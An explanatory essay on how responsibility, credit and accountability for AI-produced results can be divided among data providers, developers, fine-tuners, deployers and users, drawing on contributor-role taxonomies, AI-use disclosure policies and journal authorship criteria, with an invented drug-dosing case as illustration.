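# Assigning Responsibility Among the Many Contributors to an AI-Produced Result

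## Who contributes to an AI-produced result, and what "responsible" can mean

An AI-produced result is a finding, text, decision or action whose content came largely from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It may be a benefit, such as a correct diagnosis or a new mathematical proof, or a harm, such as a wrong prescription. Many people and organisations usually contribute to it. One company trained the model, others supplied the data, another may have adapted the model to a particular job, an employer or public body deployed it, and someone typed the request. Assigning responsibility among them means deciding what each deserves or owes for the result.

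Researchers already have rules for sharing credit for joint work, including author lists and CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles for stating who did what in a paper. Courts and accident investigators have their own rules for dealing with harms that several people helped cause. Both sets of rules are relevant to AI because the same contributors, model and data can produce a discovery in one case and an injury in another.

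### The chain of contributors

A data provider supplies, labels or curates the data from which a model learns. It decides which records to collect, what units and categories to assign to them, and what to throw away. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes among data providers both platforms that gather data from their own users and firms that assemble and label large datasets. Even a provider that has no dealings with the models others train on its data has a large indirect influence on what those models do.

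The model developer trains the general model that others build on. It chooses the training data and method, and sets the terms of access. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know the limits and known failures of their models but do not know what others will use them for. A fine-tuner then trains the model further for a narrower purpose, choosing the extra data and the tests the adapted version must pass. Fine-tuners are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, according to Reed and colleagues, although they shape the model for the settings where harm occurs.

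The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital or a bank. This is the sense used in the European Union's AI Act, whereas Reed and colleagues apply the word to the firm that adapts the model. A deployer decides who may use the system, for what purposes, and what checks an output must pass before it leads to action. Brown (2023) argues in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that, to do this well, a deployer needs information from further up the supply chain and a way to report faults to whichever supplier can fix them.

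The user is the last contributor, who gives the system its task or acts on its output. Users know best how they intend to use an answer and what would happen if it were wrong, but they may not know about weaknesses that earlier contributors have already found. The result then affects someone, such as a patient, who had no part in producing it.

One organisation can fill several of these positions. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Some developers do everything in-house, from data collection to deployment. A firm may therefore have one responsibility for how it trained a model and another for how it deployed the model. The links between organisations also branch and loop. Cen and colleagues used public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026 to map relationships among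 about 9,700 organisations, and they describe the structure as a network rather than a line. Their map misses private deals. It includes chip makers, cloud companies and investors, which contribute to nearly every AI-produced result but have only a weak connection to any particular one.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models this network as a directed graph, with an arrow from one model or dataset to another if the first was used to make the second. Whoever makes a component usually knows what went directly into it, and sometimes what went into that. A maker who can trace the inputs back only *m* steps cannot detect interactions more than *m* steps away. For example, a fine-tuner might buy a dataset without knowing that part of it came from the same material that trained the base model. The finished model may then be overconfident on the overlapping part, and the fine-tuner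 has no reason to look for the problem.

Inspecting the finished model does not help much because the contributions mix together, which the same paper compares to a blended soup. Different combinations could have produced identical behaviour, so nobody can reliably infer from the behaviour alone what each party contributed. Organisations also contribute instructions through system prompts, which are standing texts placed ahead of the user's request to steer the model. Each organisation in the chain can add one and can see only its own, according to *Position is Power* (2025).

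Developers could make up for some of this by publishing more, but many have recently published less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was just over 40, down from 58 in 2024. The criteria and the list of companies had both changed, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but some companies had also stopped disclosing things they disclosed the year before. Companies disclosed least about computing power, the use and effects of models after release, and training data, which a hospital trying to explain an injury would want to know about first.

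No single party fully understands how the system works. Reed and colleagues conclude that a rule placing all liability on one party would hold it responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it predates AI.

### Five senses of "responsible"

People who argue about responsibility often use the word to mean different things. In 1967 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated four senses: role, cause, liability and mental capacity. *Hart on Responsibility* recounts that he introduced them with a story about a drunken sea captain in which the word keeps changing its meaning. For AI-produced results, it helps to distinguish five senses: having caused the result, having had a duty, being answerable, deserving credit or blame, and being liable. Mental capacity can be left out because we can assume that the adults and companies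 concerned have it.

Causal responsibility is the broadest sense of "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts a party as causally responsible if it was a cause of the outcome, whether or not it was the main one. The paper suggests a test that lawyers call NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that were together enough to bring about the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Many parties can pass this test for the same event, and passing it does little to settle whether they deserve praise or blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it may still be wrong to blame them.

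People have duties because of the positions they hold, before anything has happened. A pharmacist has to check prescriptions, for example, and an engineer has to test software. Porter and colleagues add that some assigned duties are bad, and propose that a good one is clear, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with the holder's other duties. A duty to take over a self-driving car instantly is not achievable, even if the manual states it clearly.

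Answerability is the duty to explain a result, respond to challenges and see errors corrected. It depends on the ability to account for what one did, which Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats as the most basic kind of responsibility. A person can account for an action by justifying it (there were good enough reasons to do it) or by excusing it (there were not, but there were good reasons for being in the state of fear or confusion that led to it). *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) holds that a person in charge of an AI agent first owes an explanation of the agent's conduct, and can be blamed only if they can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. Some philosophers use "answerability" differently, to mean little more than that an action reflects the person's own judgments.

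The requirement matters in practice when AI did the thinking. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, imagines a scientist who reviews a paper and submits model-written objections they cannot evaluate or defend. The scientist is formally responsible for the review but cannot answer for it. Asking the model instead is a poor substitute, because its account of its reasoning will be plausible but, as Reed and colleagues warn, not necessarily true.

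Credit is recognition for having contributed to something good. Blame is moral criticism for a harm that a party caused or failed to prevent through some fault. On Porter and colleagues' account, blame requires a causal link to the harm, but the party must also have been able to choose otherwise and to foresee the consequences, and must have fallen short of a duty or an expected standard of care. Credit and blame also have different thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a minor wrong can reasonably earn blame, while minimally decent behaviour does not seem enough to earn praise.

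Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can exist without blame. Porter and colleagues list causation among its necessary conditions, which holds in most cases. But an employer may have to pay for a wrong an employee committed, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that this kind of vicarious responsibility does not require the responsible party to have helped cause the harm.

Only some senses of "responsible" can apply to the AI system itself. It can be a cause and have tasks, but Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot bear duties, blame or liability, because it cannot choose to refrain from acting and no legal system treats it as a person. Whatever part the system played, we have to look to the people and institutions around it for someone to answer for the result.

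The different senses of "responsible" do not always apply to the same people, as one accident shows. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle with automated driving killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver failed to watch and intervene, which was her job. Uber had failed to build enough protection against such failures into the vehicle, and Porter and colleagues also point to a weak safety culture. Both the driver and the company had duties, and both were causes of the death. The driver could answer for her own attention, but only the company could explain its engineering. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and alone carried criminal liability, because prosecutors did not charge the Uber division concerned. Porter and colleagues agree that she was negligent but still regard the outcome as an example of a "liability sink", in which the nearest human bears the legal consequences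 of failures that began much further up the chain. Who must compensate the family is a separate legal question that a conviction does not settle.

### A wrong dose and its twin

In an invented case that includes all five positions, a hospital gave its doctors a drug-dosing assistant. A model developer trained the general model underneath it but took no part in the medical version. A data provider sold old prescribing records in which the units for one drug were mislabelled because a clinic had entered patients' weights in kilograms in a column headed "pounds". A fine-tuner trained the model on those records and skipped a test that would have compared its doses with a standard dosing table. The hospital stopped having a pharmacist check each dose. A doctor asked the assistant for a dose and accepted the answer, and the patient came to harm.

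If the right dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram, a 70-kilogram patient should get 350 milligrams. The faulty records list that patient's weight as 70 pounds, or about 32 kilograms, so a model trained on them learns a dose of roughly 11 milligrams per kilogram. The next 70-kilogram patient then gets about 770 milligrams, 2.2 times the correct dose. That could injure someone, and a busy doctor might not notice the error.

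Real medical products are built in much the same way. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues describe an app that summarises doctors' visits. One organisation supplies the language model, a second fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals provide the data. Brown describes a tool for finding lung cancer on X-rays. Its developer bought the voice-recognition component from another company.

In the twin case the outcome is good. The assistant has kept records of the doses it recommended and how the patients fared. The doctor asks it to look for patterns, and it reports that people who take a common blood-pressure medicine need less of another drug, one for which the units were correct. A later trial confirms the finding. The same five parties contributed to the finding, with the same histories. The fine-tuner skipped the same test, but skipping it didn't affect this result.

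*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) sketches an automatic way to divide the money from an AI-generated discovery: a licensing fee for the data provider, a payment to the model developer for computing, and the main reward for the human expert who directed the AI. In the twin case, most of the reward would go to the doctor, which is defensible. The proposal covers only rewards, and the wrong-dose case shows why. Dividing the burden the same way would put most of it on the doctor, as a liability sink, and none on the fine-tuner that skipped the test or the hospital that removed the pharmacist.

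*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) asks who is responsible for errors and who gets credit for insights when AI works on a problem, and notes that these may not be the same party. The rules researchers use to share credit may also help show who must answer for an error, because they already require people to state who did what, and nobody could sort out the wrong dose without such a statement. But credit and answerability already differ in ordinary work. Ye reports that journalists in Chinese newsrooms were reluctant to tell colleagues they used AI, for fear of looking lazy or careless, even though a journalist can stand fully behind a text that AI helped to draft. A list of contributions also covers only what people did, so it would leave out the test that the fine-tuner never ran and the check that the hospital stopped making, which are two of the most important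 facts about the wrong dose.

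## Recording who did what: contributor roles and statements of AI use

Dividing responsibility for a result starts with a record of who did what. Research journals have a standard format for this record, the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), which grew out of a workshop that Harvard University and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, led in 2012. The PLOS journals had been printing contribution statements since 2003, using a list of five tasks such as "Performed the experiments". According to *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023), CRediT's organisers settled on 14 roles in 2015 and PLOS began switching to them a year later. The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US body, publishes the list, which became the American National Standard ANSI/NISO Z39.104-2022 on January 14, 2022 (NISO, 2022).

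Outsiders can learn little about who did what from an ordinary author list. In biomedicine the first author usually did most of the work and the last usually led the laboratory, but other disciplines order names quite differently, as Eggleton and Keirs (2025) point out in *Why it's important to know who did what in a research paper*. CRediT replaces this guesswork with named roles. One person can hold several roles, several people can share one, and authors leave out any that do not apply.

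The table gives shortened definitions from NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022) and lists the roles for the twin discovery, the drug interaction that the hospital's dosing assistant found. Suppose four people write the paper: the doctor who asked the assistant to look for patterns, the hospital's data manager, a statistician, and the head of the trial that confirmed the finding.

| Role | What it covers | Who gets it |
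|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas and overall research goals | Doctor |
| Data curation | Labelling, cleaning and maintaining data | Data manager |
| Formal analysis | Statistical or computational analysis | Doctor, statistician |
| Funding acquisition | Getting the money | Trial head |
| Investigation | Running experiments or collecting evidence | Trial head, doctor |
| Methodology | Designing methods and models | Statistician |
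| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the work | Trial head |
| Resources | Supplying materials, patients, computing or analysis tools | Trial head |
| Software | Writing programs and testing existing code | Left out |
| Supervision | Overseeing and leading the research | Trial head |
| Validation | Verifying that results can be reproduced | Statistician |
| Visualization | Preparing figures | Statistician |
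| Writing – original draft | Writing the first draft | Doctor |
| Writing – review & editing | Commenting and revising | All four |

### Who is missing

The model developer, the data provider and the fine-tuner do not appear, and the hospital appears only through its staff. The definitions do not exclude them. "Resources" covers computing and analysis tools, which the developer supplied. "Software" would suit both the developer and the fine-tuner, and "Data curation" describes the data provider's business. NISO's *For researchers* also recommends listing people who contributed but do not qualify as authors. But the submitting author normally fills in the form, and a doctor does not know who cleaned the records at the company that sold them to another company.

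Adding the firms' names would not help much, because the entry "Data curation: the records company" would be the same whether or not the company had labelled its units correctly. The Validation line does not help either, because it refers to the statistician's work on the trial. If the statement had no Validation line, a reader could not tell whether nobody had checked anything or the authors had thought the role irrelevant.

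The assistant is also missing, although it found the pattern. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) notes that CRediT's designers had human contributors in mind, so an AI system's work is credited to whoever used it. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*, give example tasks for each role, and those for Formal analysis include applying AI models to predict outcomes. Developing hypotheses comes under Conceptualization. The doctor therefore holds both roles, although the assistant produced the hypothesis and the analysis in response to a typed request.

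A reader cannot tell this doctor from one who suspected the drug interaction for years and used the assistant to confirm it. *Rethinking Publication* (2026) makes the general point that CRediT separates the contributors but gives no way to judge whether a contribution went beyond what an automated system could have done. The reader also cannot tell whether the statistician validated the trial result, the original pattern, or the assistant's way of counting patients, because a role applies to a person's contribution to the paper and not to any particular passage or calculation.

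### CRediT in use

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has used CRediT to help resolve authorship disputes in its in-house research programme, which handles about a dozen new ones a year. *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool* (Partin and Hosseini, 2025) describes the formal process. A neutral fact-finder gives the disputants a spreadsheet of the 14 roles with their definitions, and they fill in what each researcher contributed. This may be the first time they have described the work in the same terms. In a second spreadsheet, which lists every figure in the paper, they enter who acquired, analysed or interpreted the data behind it. They may also have to give dates, because some disputes start when a researcher leaves and colleagues continue the project. An official then makes a binding decision about who is listed as an author and in what order.

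About three quarters of the reported conflicts end within a few months. That figure includes informal settlements, and Partin and Hosseini have no comparison group of disputes handled without CRediT, so we can't tell from it how much the spreadsheet helped. Partin works at the NIH and Hosseini has helped to develop CRediT's guidance, but they are frank about its limits. To make CRediT useful, the NIH had to add the figure-by-figure sheet, the dates and a column for notes. Fact-finders still hold interviews and read drafts and laboratory notes.

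The CRediT roles do not show who contributed most. Months of data collection and one good idea each get a line, and the standard does not rank them. Publishers may ask whether each person's part in a shared role was "lead", "equal" or "supporting", but NISO describes this as optional and "not currently part of the CRediT standard". A February 2026 letter to *Nature*, *The Contributor Role Taxonomy tool must serve to record extent of authorship*, agrees that CRediT has made authorship more transparent and calls for recording the extent of each contribution as well as its type.

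Grades would make the twin statement slightly more accurate, since the statistician could be listed as "lead" for Formal analysis and the doctor as "supporting". But a grade only compares people within one role, so it can't show whether leading on Visualization mattered more than leading on Conceptualization. Partin and Hosseini also doubt that anyone could devise a workable scoring system, because the time a task takes is a poor guide to its importance and some contributions rest on experience that nobody can measure.

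All of this assumes authors fill in the form honestly. *Beyond authorship* (2025), a study of contribution statements in the journal *PLOS ONE*, notes that editors often struggle to verify them. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) is more critical, arguing that someone who did not earn authorship can claim a minimal contribution or a vague role, and CRediT will make the claim look respectable. That seems too hard on CRediT, since a plain author list requires even less information, but a tidy grid of roles can look more reliable than it is.

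Use of the roles is also uneven. Hosseini and colleagues report that 22.5% of papers published in 2024 with full text in one large database used them, or about 849,000 papers. The practice is most common in engineering and the biomedical, biological and chemical sciences. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) reports that contribution statements of any kind are still uncommon in research on data visualisation and human–computer interaction. Many journals print the roles only as a sentence at the end of the paper, where databases do not pick them up. Crossref, which collects publishers' data about their papers, planned to add the roles to its records in 2026. The roles have not changed since 2015. The committee that manages them knows that AI has changed research, but Hosseini and colleagues say the resources for a revision are "currently unavailable".

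### Statements of AI use

Journals and conferences have instead added a separate statement about AI. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found policies on such statements at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. Most of the 35 borrow closely from four professional societies, none of which specifies what details a statement should contain. One of these, the Association for Computing Machinery, offers a sample sentence saying that ChatGPT generated sections of the work, "including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." An author who copied it would be telling readers that almost anything in the paper might have come from ChatGPT.

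Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer science researchers how necessary it is to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, and analysed 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences, EMNLP 2025 and ICLR 2026. Respondents thought disclosure most necessary when AI proposes hypotheses, helps develop theory or generates synthetic data, and more necessary when humans are less involved. They thought it much less necessary when AI improves readability. Yet authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code. Respondents also consistently expected authors to declare that they take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR statements did not include this declaration.

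Both conferences already had disclosure policies, and 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP and 64% of those submitted to ICLR included a statement. Disclosure is much rarer in medicine. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose the use of a language model, and a finding that revealing AI help lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. They argue that disclosure has to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable, because an author who discloses bears this penalty personally while everybody else benefits.

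Requiring disclosure of AI use is not enough if the rule is vague. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes reviewing for SODA 2027, an algorithms conference that required disclosure. At least 12 of the 42 papers in Kretschmer's pile were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Few authors who tried to comply gave enough detail to be useful, and those who broke the rule were rarely disciplined. One group admitted that they had never read their own submission, which language models had written in full.

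For the twin discovery, the four authors might write that they used an AI assistant to analyze data and polish the text, and that they take responsibility for the content. That would satisfy most of these policies and be better than most of the statements at EMNLP. But readers would not know that the central idea came from the assistant, or which of the four had examined how the assistant reached it. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted work in information theory, warns that clear text does not establish that any human understood or endorsed the claims. It suggests describing the human and AI parts of a paper separately.

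### More detailed records

Several proposals from 2026 would record more than this. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, wants papers to declare AI contributions by category, such as hypothesis suggestion, experimental design, data analysis, code generation, literature review or writing assistance. Papers would also name the human responsible for verifying each contribution and give the model's exact version, access date, system prompt and sampling settings, which control how much the model's answers vary.

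The twin paper could then say "hypothesis suggestion: dosing assistant, verified by the trial head" and "data analysis: dosing assistant, verified by the statistician". This improves on the CRediT statement because anyone who doubts the analysis knows whom to ask. But "verified" might mean that the statistician repeated the analysis or only glanced at it. Mo separately proposes three levels of checking, from automated tests to a full human review, and the paper would have to state which one the verifier used. The entries identify the developer only by the name of a model, and they omit the data provider.

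*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) addresses a different problem, that databases cannot distinguish an AI system posing as a researcher from a human researcher. In an earlier project that Monperrus worked on, an automated identity published more than a dozen papers and received citations and an invitation to review for a journal. Under AICID, each AI scientist would get a permanent identifier and a public record of its model, version, operator and date of creation. The record must link to at least one person's ORCID, the identifier that human researchers use. Vidal and Monperrus deliberately leave open whether an AI system may be an author, since journals need to recognise AI systems whether they accept them as authors or ban them.

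An identifier of this kind does not show what the system did in any given paper. The operator also decides whether a new model needs a new identifier, so one identifier may cover several models with different faults. A bigger difficulty is that only people can hold an ORCID, so neither a hospital nor a fine-tuner can be the responsible party in the record. For the dosing assistant, the obvious candidate is the doctor. Vidal and Monperrus want the link so that someone is accountable if a paper turns out to contain fabricated data, which is reasonable when one researcher sets up and runs the system. When a chain of organisations built it, the link places responsibility on the nearest person, much as happened after the Uber crash.

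*Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes documenting the AI run itself with an inspection card. The card lists the type of model, its settings, the intended use, the limitations and the files released, plus a hash of the input, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The paper includes a completed card for a literature review that a small Llama model helped to draft. This card describes the machine in detail, down to the maximum length of an answer, but its entry for human oversight is one sentence saying that the authors verified all interpretations, claims and references. With four authors, as in the twin discovery, any of them could have done the checking, or each might have assumed that another had. Binkyte and colleagues also withheld the interaction transcripts to stay anonymous during review, and supplied hashes instead. A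 hash can show that nobody has changed a transcript, but it doesn't let outsiders read it.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a "dialog report" that would record decisions. They start from the problem that a check can pass without testing what the author meant. In the twin case, "patients on this medicine need less of the drug" might mean that doctors had been giving them less, or that a smaller dose works equally well for them. A program that confirms the first reading has not tested the second, and only the second would justify changing anyone's dose.

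Eigner and colleagues therefore require human involvement at four points. The human states the claims before the run, reviews how the software interpreted them, decides what to do about each mismatch, and confirms the borderline entries in a final report that shows which decisions came from the human and which from the AI. Such a report would show whether a doctor had accepted everything the assistant suggested. In a small mathematical trial, their system split an ambiguous claim into two readings, then refuted one and proved the other. But the framework has roles only for a human, an AI system, checking tools and an auditor. It begins with the research, after the data provider and the fine-tuner have finished their work.

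A provenance log could trace a result further back. Mo proposes that research software record its own steps automatically, linking each analysis to the data it used and each conclusion to the results behind it. If an input later changes, the software flags everything that depended on it. Some evidence suggests that such logs are worth having. Mo cites an evaluation of two AI systems that write research papers, which found faults such as hand-picked benchmarks and test data leaking into training. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and detecting them required the logs and the code. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) also lists complete provenance among the conditions for developing such systems. The logs require storage and extra documentation, and they raise privacy concerns, which would matter a great deal in a hospital.

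A log that covered the whole chain would restore the developer, the data provider and the fine-tuner to the record. An automatic scheme for sharing rewards, such as the one in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, would need at least this much. But the log would not show which inputs made a difference. For example, it would list the mislabelled patient weights as an input to the twin discovery, because the fine-tuner trained the assistant on them, even though the finding concerned a drug whose units were correct. Someone giving credit by causal contribution could use the log to identify which inputs to consider, but would still have to work out what would have happened without each one.

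### Doing the work and answering for it

Mo's named verifiers and AICID's operators also address a weakness in CRediT that would exist even without AI. CRediT roles record what someone did, but not what they must answer for. If a reader in the twin case finds that the hospital recorded some patients' outcomes wrongly, they can't tell from the data manager's Data curation role whether the data manager has to explain the error, correct it, or only confirm having cleaned the table. Supervision comes closest to naming someone who answers for the whole paper, as Partin and Hosseini observe, but there are no agreed norms for assigning it and research groups interpret it differently.

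CRediT's defenders can reply that its makers designed it to describe work, so it is unfair to fault it for not listing duties. The record partly supports them. Allen and Scott, in *Greater Clarity and Recognition of Who Did What*, hoped when the scheme was new that it would reduce authorship disputes. But NISO says that CRediT is "NOT intended to define what constitutes authorship" (its capitals), and refers editors to other sources for that, including the authorship criteria of medical journals. The defence holds for a journal that applies those criteria and prints the roles alongside them, because that journal is using CRediT as intended.

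Some publishers present contributor roles as a source of accountability. IOP Publishing has adopted CRediT across the journals it owns, and two of its managers, Eggleton and Keirs, write that authors can now "take responsibility for their specific contributions". In 2018 *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication*, which already paired contributions with responsibilities in its title, recommended that journals commit to CRediT. The front page of NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)* site lists accountability among the things that contributor information supports. NISO can fairly answer that supporting accountability is different from assigning it. But a publisher that tells its authors the roles let them take responsibility can less easily claim, when something goes wrong, that the roles were only descriptions.

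IOP's version, in which all authors answer for their own parts, is at least clear, and it may be enough for much ordinary research. Its weakness is that no author clearly answers for an error between the parts, such as the mislabelled units behind the wrong dose. In the twin discovery, somebody has to answer for whether the trial tested the same pattern that the assistant found, and checking that is part of neither the doctor's contribution nor the statistician's.

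AI also weakens the claim that CRediT at least describes the work accurately. When people do their own analysis, the person listed under Formal analysis can usually explain it, so the description is a fair guide to who can answer questions about the work. The doctor in the twin case qualifies for that role under CRediT's own examples but may be unable to explain any of the analysis. A journal could fix much of this with little effort by keeping the 14 roles and also asking, for each one, what an AI system did and which person will answer questions about it. That would still leave up to 14 people answering for separate parts and nobody answering for the paper as a whole.

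## Naming who answers for a published finding

Medical journals try to prevent this through their definition of an author. The best-known definition comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and every author must meet all of them:

1. making a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
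2. drafting the paper, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. giving final approval to the published version;
4. agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part of it.

Authors have finished contributing to, drafting and approving a paper by the time it appears. Accountability is a promise about what they will do if somebody later challenges the paper, and no CRediT role includes that promise. The ICMJE adds that authors should be able to identify which co-author is responsible for each part they did not do themselves, and should have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' work. A reader who doubts one table can then write to any author and learn who made it. Raising money or generally supervising a research group does not by itself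 make someone an author, even if that person heads the laboratory.

People disagree about how much the promise covers. Helgesson and Eriksson (2017), in *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, report that colleagues often take it to make every author personally responsible for every part. They reply that this reading is reasonable "only if one stops reading after the first occurrence of 'the work'". They argue that an author whose paper comes under suspicion must help the investigators, for example by handing over research protocols and emails, but is responsible for fraud only if the author took part in it, encouraged it, or knew or suspected and did nothing. Some codes are stricter, such as the 2017 code of ALLEA, the federation of European academies, which makes all authors fully responsible for a publication unless otherwise specified.

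Helgesson and Eriksson's reading fits the wording better. It also separates answerability from blame, since a statistician whose colleague invented data deserves no blame but still owes readers help in finding out what happened. The two are confused often enough that The Ethics Blog, from Uppsala University's research ethics centre, recommends spelling out the criterion. But under this modest reading, all the authors can promise that a question will get an answer without any of them having to give it. The ICMJE does expect a corresponding author to respond to critiques after publication, but that job is mainly communication, and whoever does it may not understand the disputed part.

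### What the ICMJE asks of authors who use AI

In January 2026 the ICMJE expanded its guidance on AI into a new Section V (ICMJE, 2026). The opening principles, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, state that humans are "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of anything AI helped to generate. Authors must disclose which tool they used and for what purpose, in both the cover letter and the paper. They report help with writing in the acknowledgments, and AI used to collect data, analyse it or make figures in the methods section.

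Authors must also check and edit the output, find and cite the proper sources, obtain any permissions, and be able to assert that the paper contains no plagiarism, including in images the AI produced. They may not list an AI system as an author. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* also rules out citing AI-generated material as a primary source, and warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Journals must detect undisclosed use before they can penalize it. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask authors about AI and to be aware that some will not disclose it.

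Section V places duties on authors, reviewers, editors and publishers, but not on the company that made the tool, although that company may be the only one that knows why the tool made a particular mistake.

### Why journals bar AI systems from authorship

The ICMJE's reasoning on AI authorship comes down to a short argument:

1. An author must be accountable for the work.
2. An AI system cannot be accountable.
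3. So an AI system cannot be an author, and the humans who submit the work answer for all of it.

The same reasoning appears in other fields. The philosophy journal *Ethics* requires authors to take "full moral and legal responsibility" for their submissions and therefore excludes AI tools (Daily Nous, *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, 2025). The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2025) accepts only humans as authors and holds them responsible for all of a paper's content, whatever tools they used.

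In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) rejects the idea that authors must be accountable. He criticizes the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, for barring AI authors because they can't be accountable. Levy would clearly be right if accountability meant being able to defend every part of a paper, because a geneticist and a statistician who write together often can't defend each other's work. But the ICMJE sets a lower standard that both can meet, a promise to get questions resolved.

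Even that standard has an exception. The medical publisher BMJ lets a researcher who died during the work be listed as an author. BMJ's *Authorship and contributorship* requires surviving authors to fill the roles of corresponding author and guarantor, the person who takes responsibility for the whole paper. So a journal can credit someone who cannot answer for the paper, provided that someone else can. This weakens the case against ever listing an AI system as an author, but it doesn't justify publishing without an accountable human.

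Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, considers an agent accountable if a forum, such as a journal's readers, can request information about its actions, discuss that information with it, and sanction it. A chatbot can provide and discuss such information, though not reliably. It is harder to sanction, because a journal's ban would hurt a dishonest author's career, but if the journal banned a model, the operator could switch to another. Kun thinks that too much of today's AI fails these tests and looks for ways to make it accountable, so the premise that AI cannot be accountable may describe current systems better than future ones.

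Bioethics Today's *Editors' Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies* allows that an AI system might explain how it produced an article, but holds that only persons can be morally responsible. It admits that this may look like settling the question "by sheer stipulation". Journals are entitled to stipulate who should answer for a finding, since they created the role of author and need someone who will correct the record, but their rule does not show that the people it names are able to answer for it.

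### From "the AI cannot answer" to "these humans can"

The ICMJE says that chatbots cannot be responsible for a paper and continues, "Therefore, humans are responsible". This is sensible, because otherwise authors could blame their software for anything, but it may assign a duty that nobody can carry out. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes an author as someone able to defend the work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. It argues that a system's opacity does not remove this duty but calls for better ways of tracking responsibility. However, a person who can't follow an AI-written proof lacks the understanding to defend it, even though they can still retract it, which takes only authority over the paper.

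People already sign work they did not write. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) compares the user of a language model to a senior author, the scientist who leads a project while others do much of the writing. The comparison works well for drafting but less well for reasoning. A senior author who can't answer a question about the analysis can usually ask the junior colleague who did it, but if a model did the analysis, there may be no such colleague.

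In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 mathematics manuscripts that one of its internal models had produced, containing nearly 400 results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, says mathematicians will need years to make sense of them. Within two days, according to the public record, OpenAI had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and removed three papers over a sign error. OpenAI could therefore correct its papers quickly, but explaining to a sceptical reader why one of the remaining proofs works requires somebody who has understood it.

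A computer can do part of the checking. OpenAI said it had formalised 300 of the main results in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. That is about 42% of the number of manuscripts. When a proof passes, its signatory can be certain that the formal statement is true without following the argument. But they still have to answer for whether that statement matches the claim in the paper's introduction, and for whether the paper credits earlier work. Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, so whoever signs a clinical finding cannot leave even its correctness to software.

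### One person who vouches for the whole

The idea of a guarantor predates these disputes. Rennie, Yank and Emanuel (1997), in *When Authorship Fails*, argued that authorship suits a paper with one author, but that credit and responsibility become "obscured and diluted" as teams grow and their members specialise. They proposed dropping the word "author" and listing everyone who took part as a contributor, with a statement of what each had done, so readers would know whom to credit and whom to ask. Certain named contributors would also be guarantors of the integrity of the entire work. This would have ended the distinction between authors and the people they merely thank, but the ICMJE considered the change and kept authorship.

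According to *Authorship Matrix*, Rennie and colleagues expected a guarantor to have contributed substantially and to have made an extra effort to organise, oversee and double-check the project. *Authorship Matrix* itself recommends a single guarantor for papers with up to about five authors, because sharing the job would dilute it. That person must be ready to defend every part of the paper before and after publication. The natural choice is usually a senior researcher who started the work, secured the funding and led the team.

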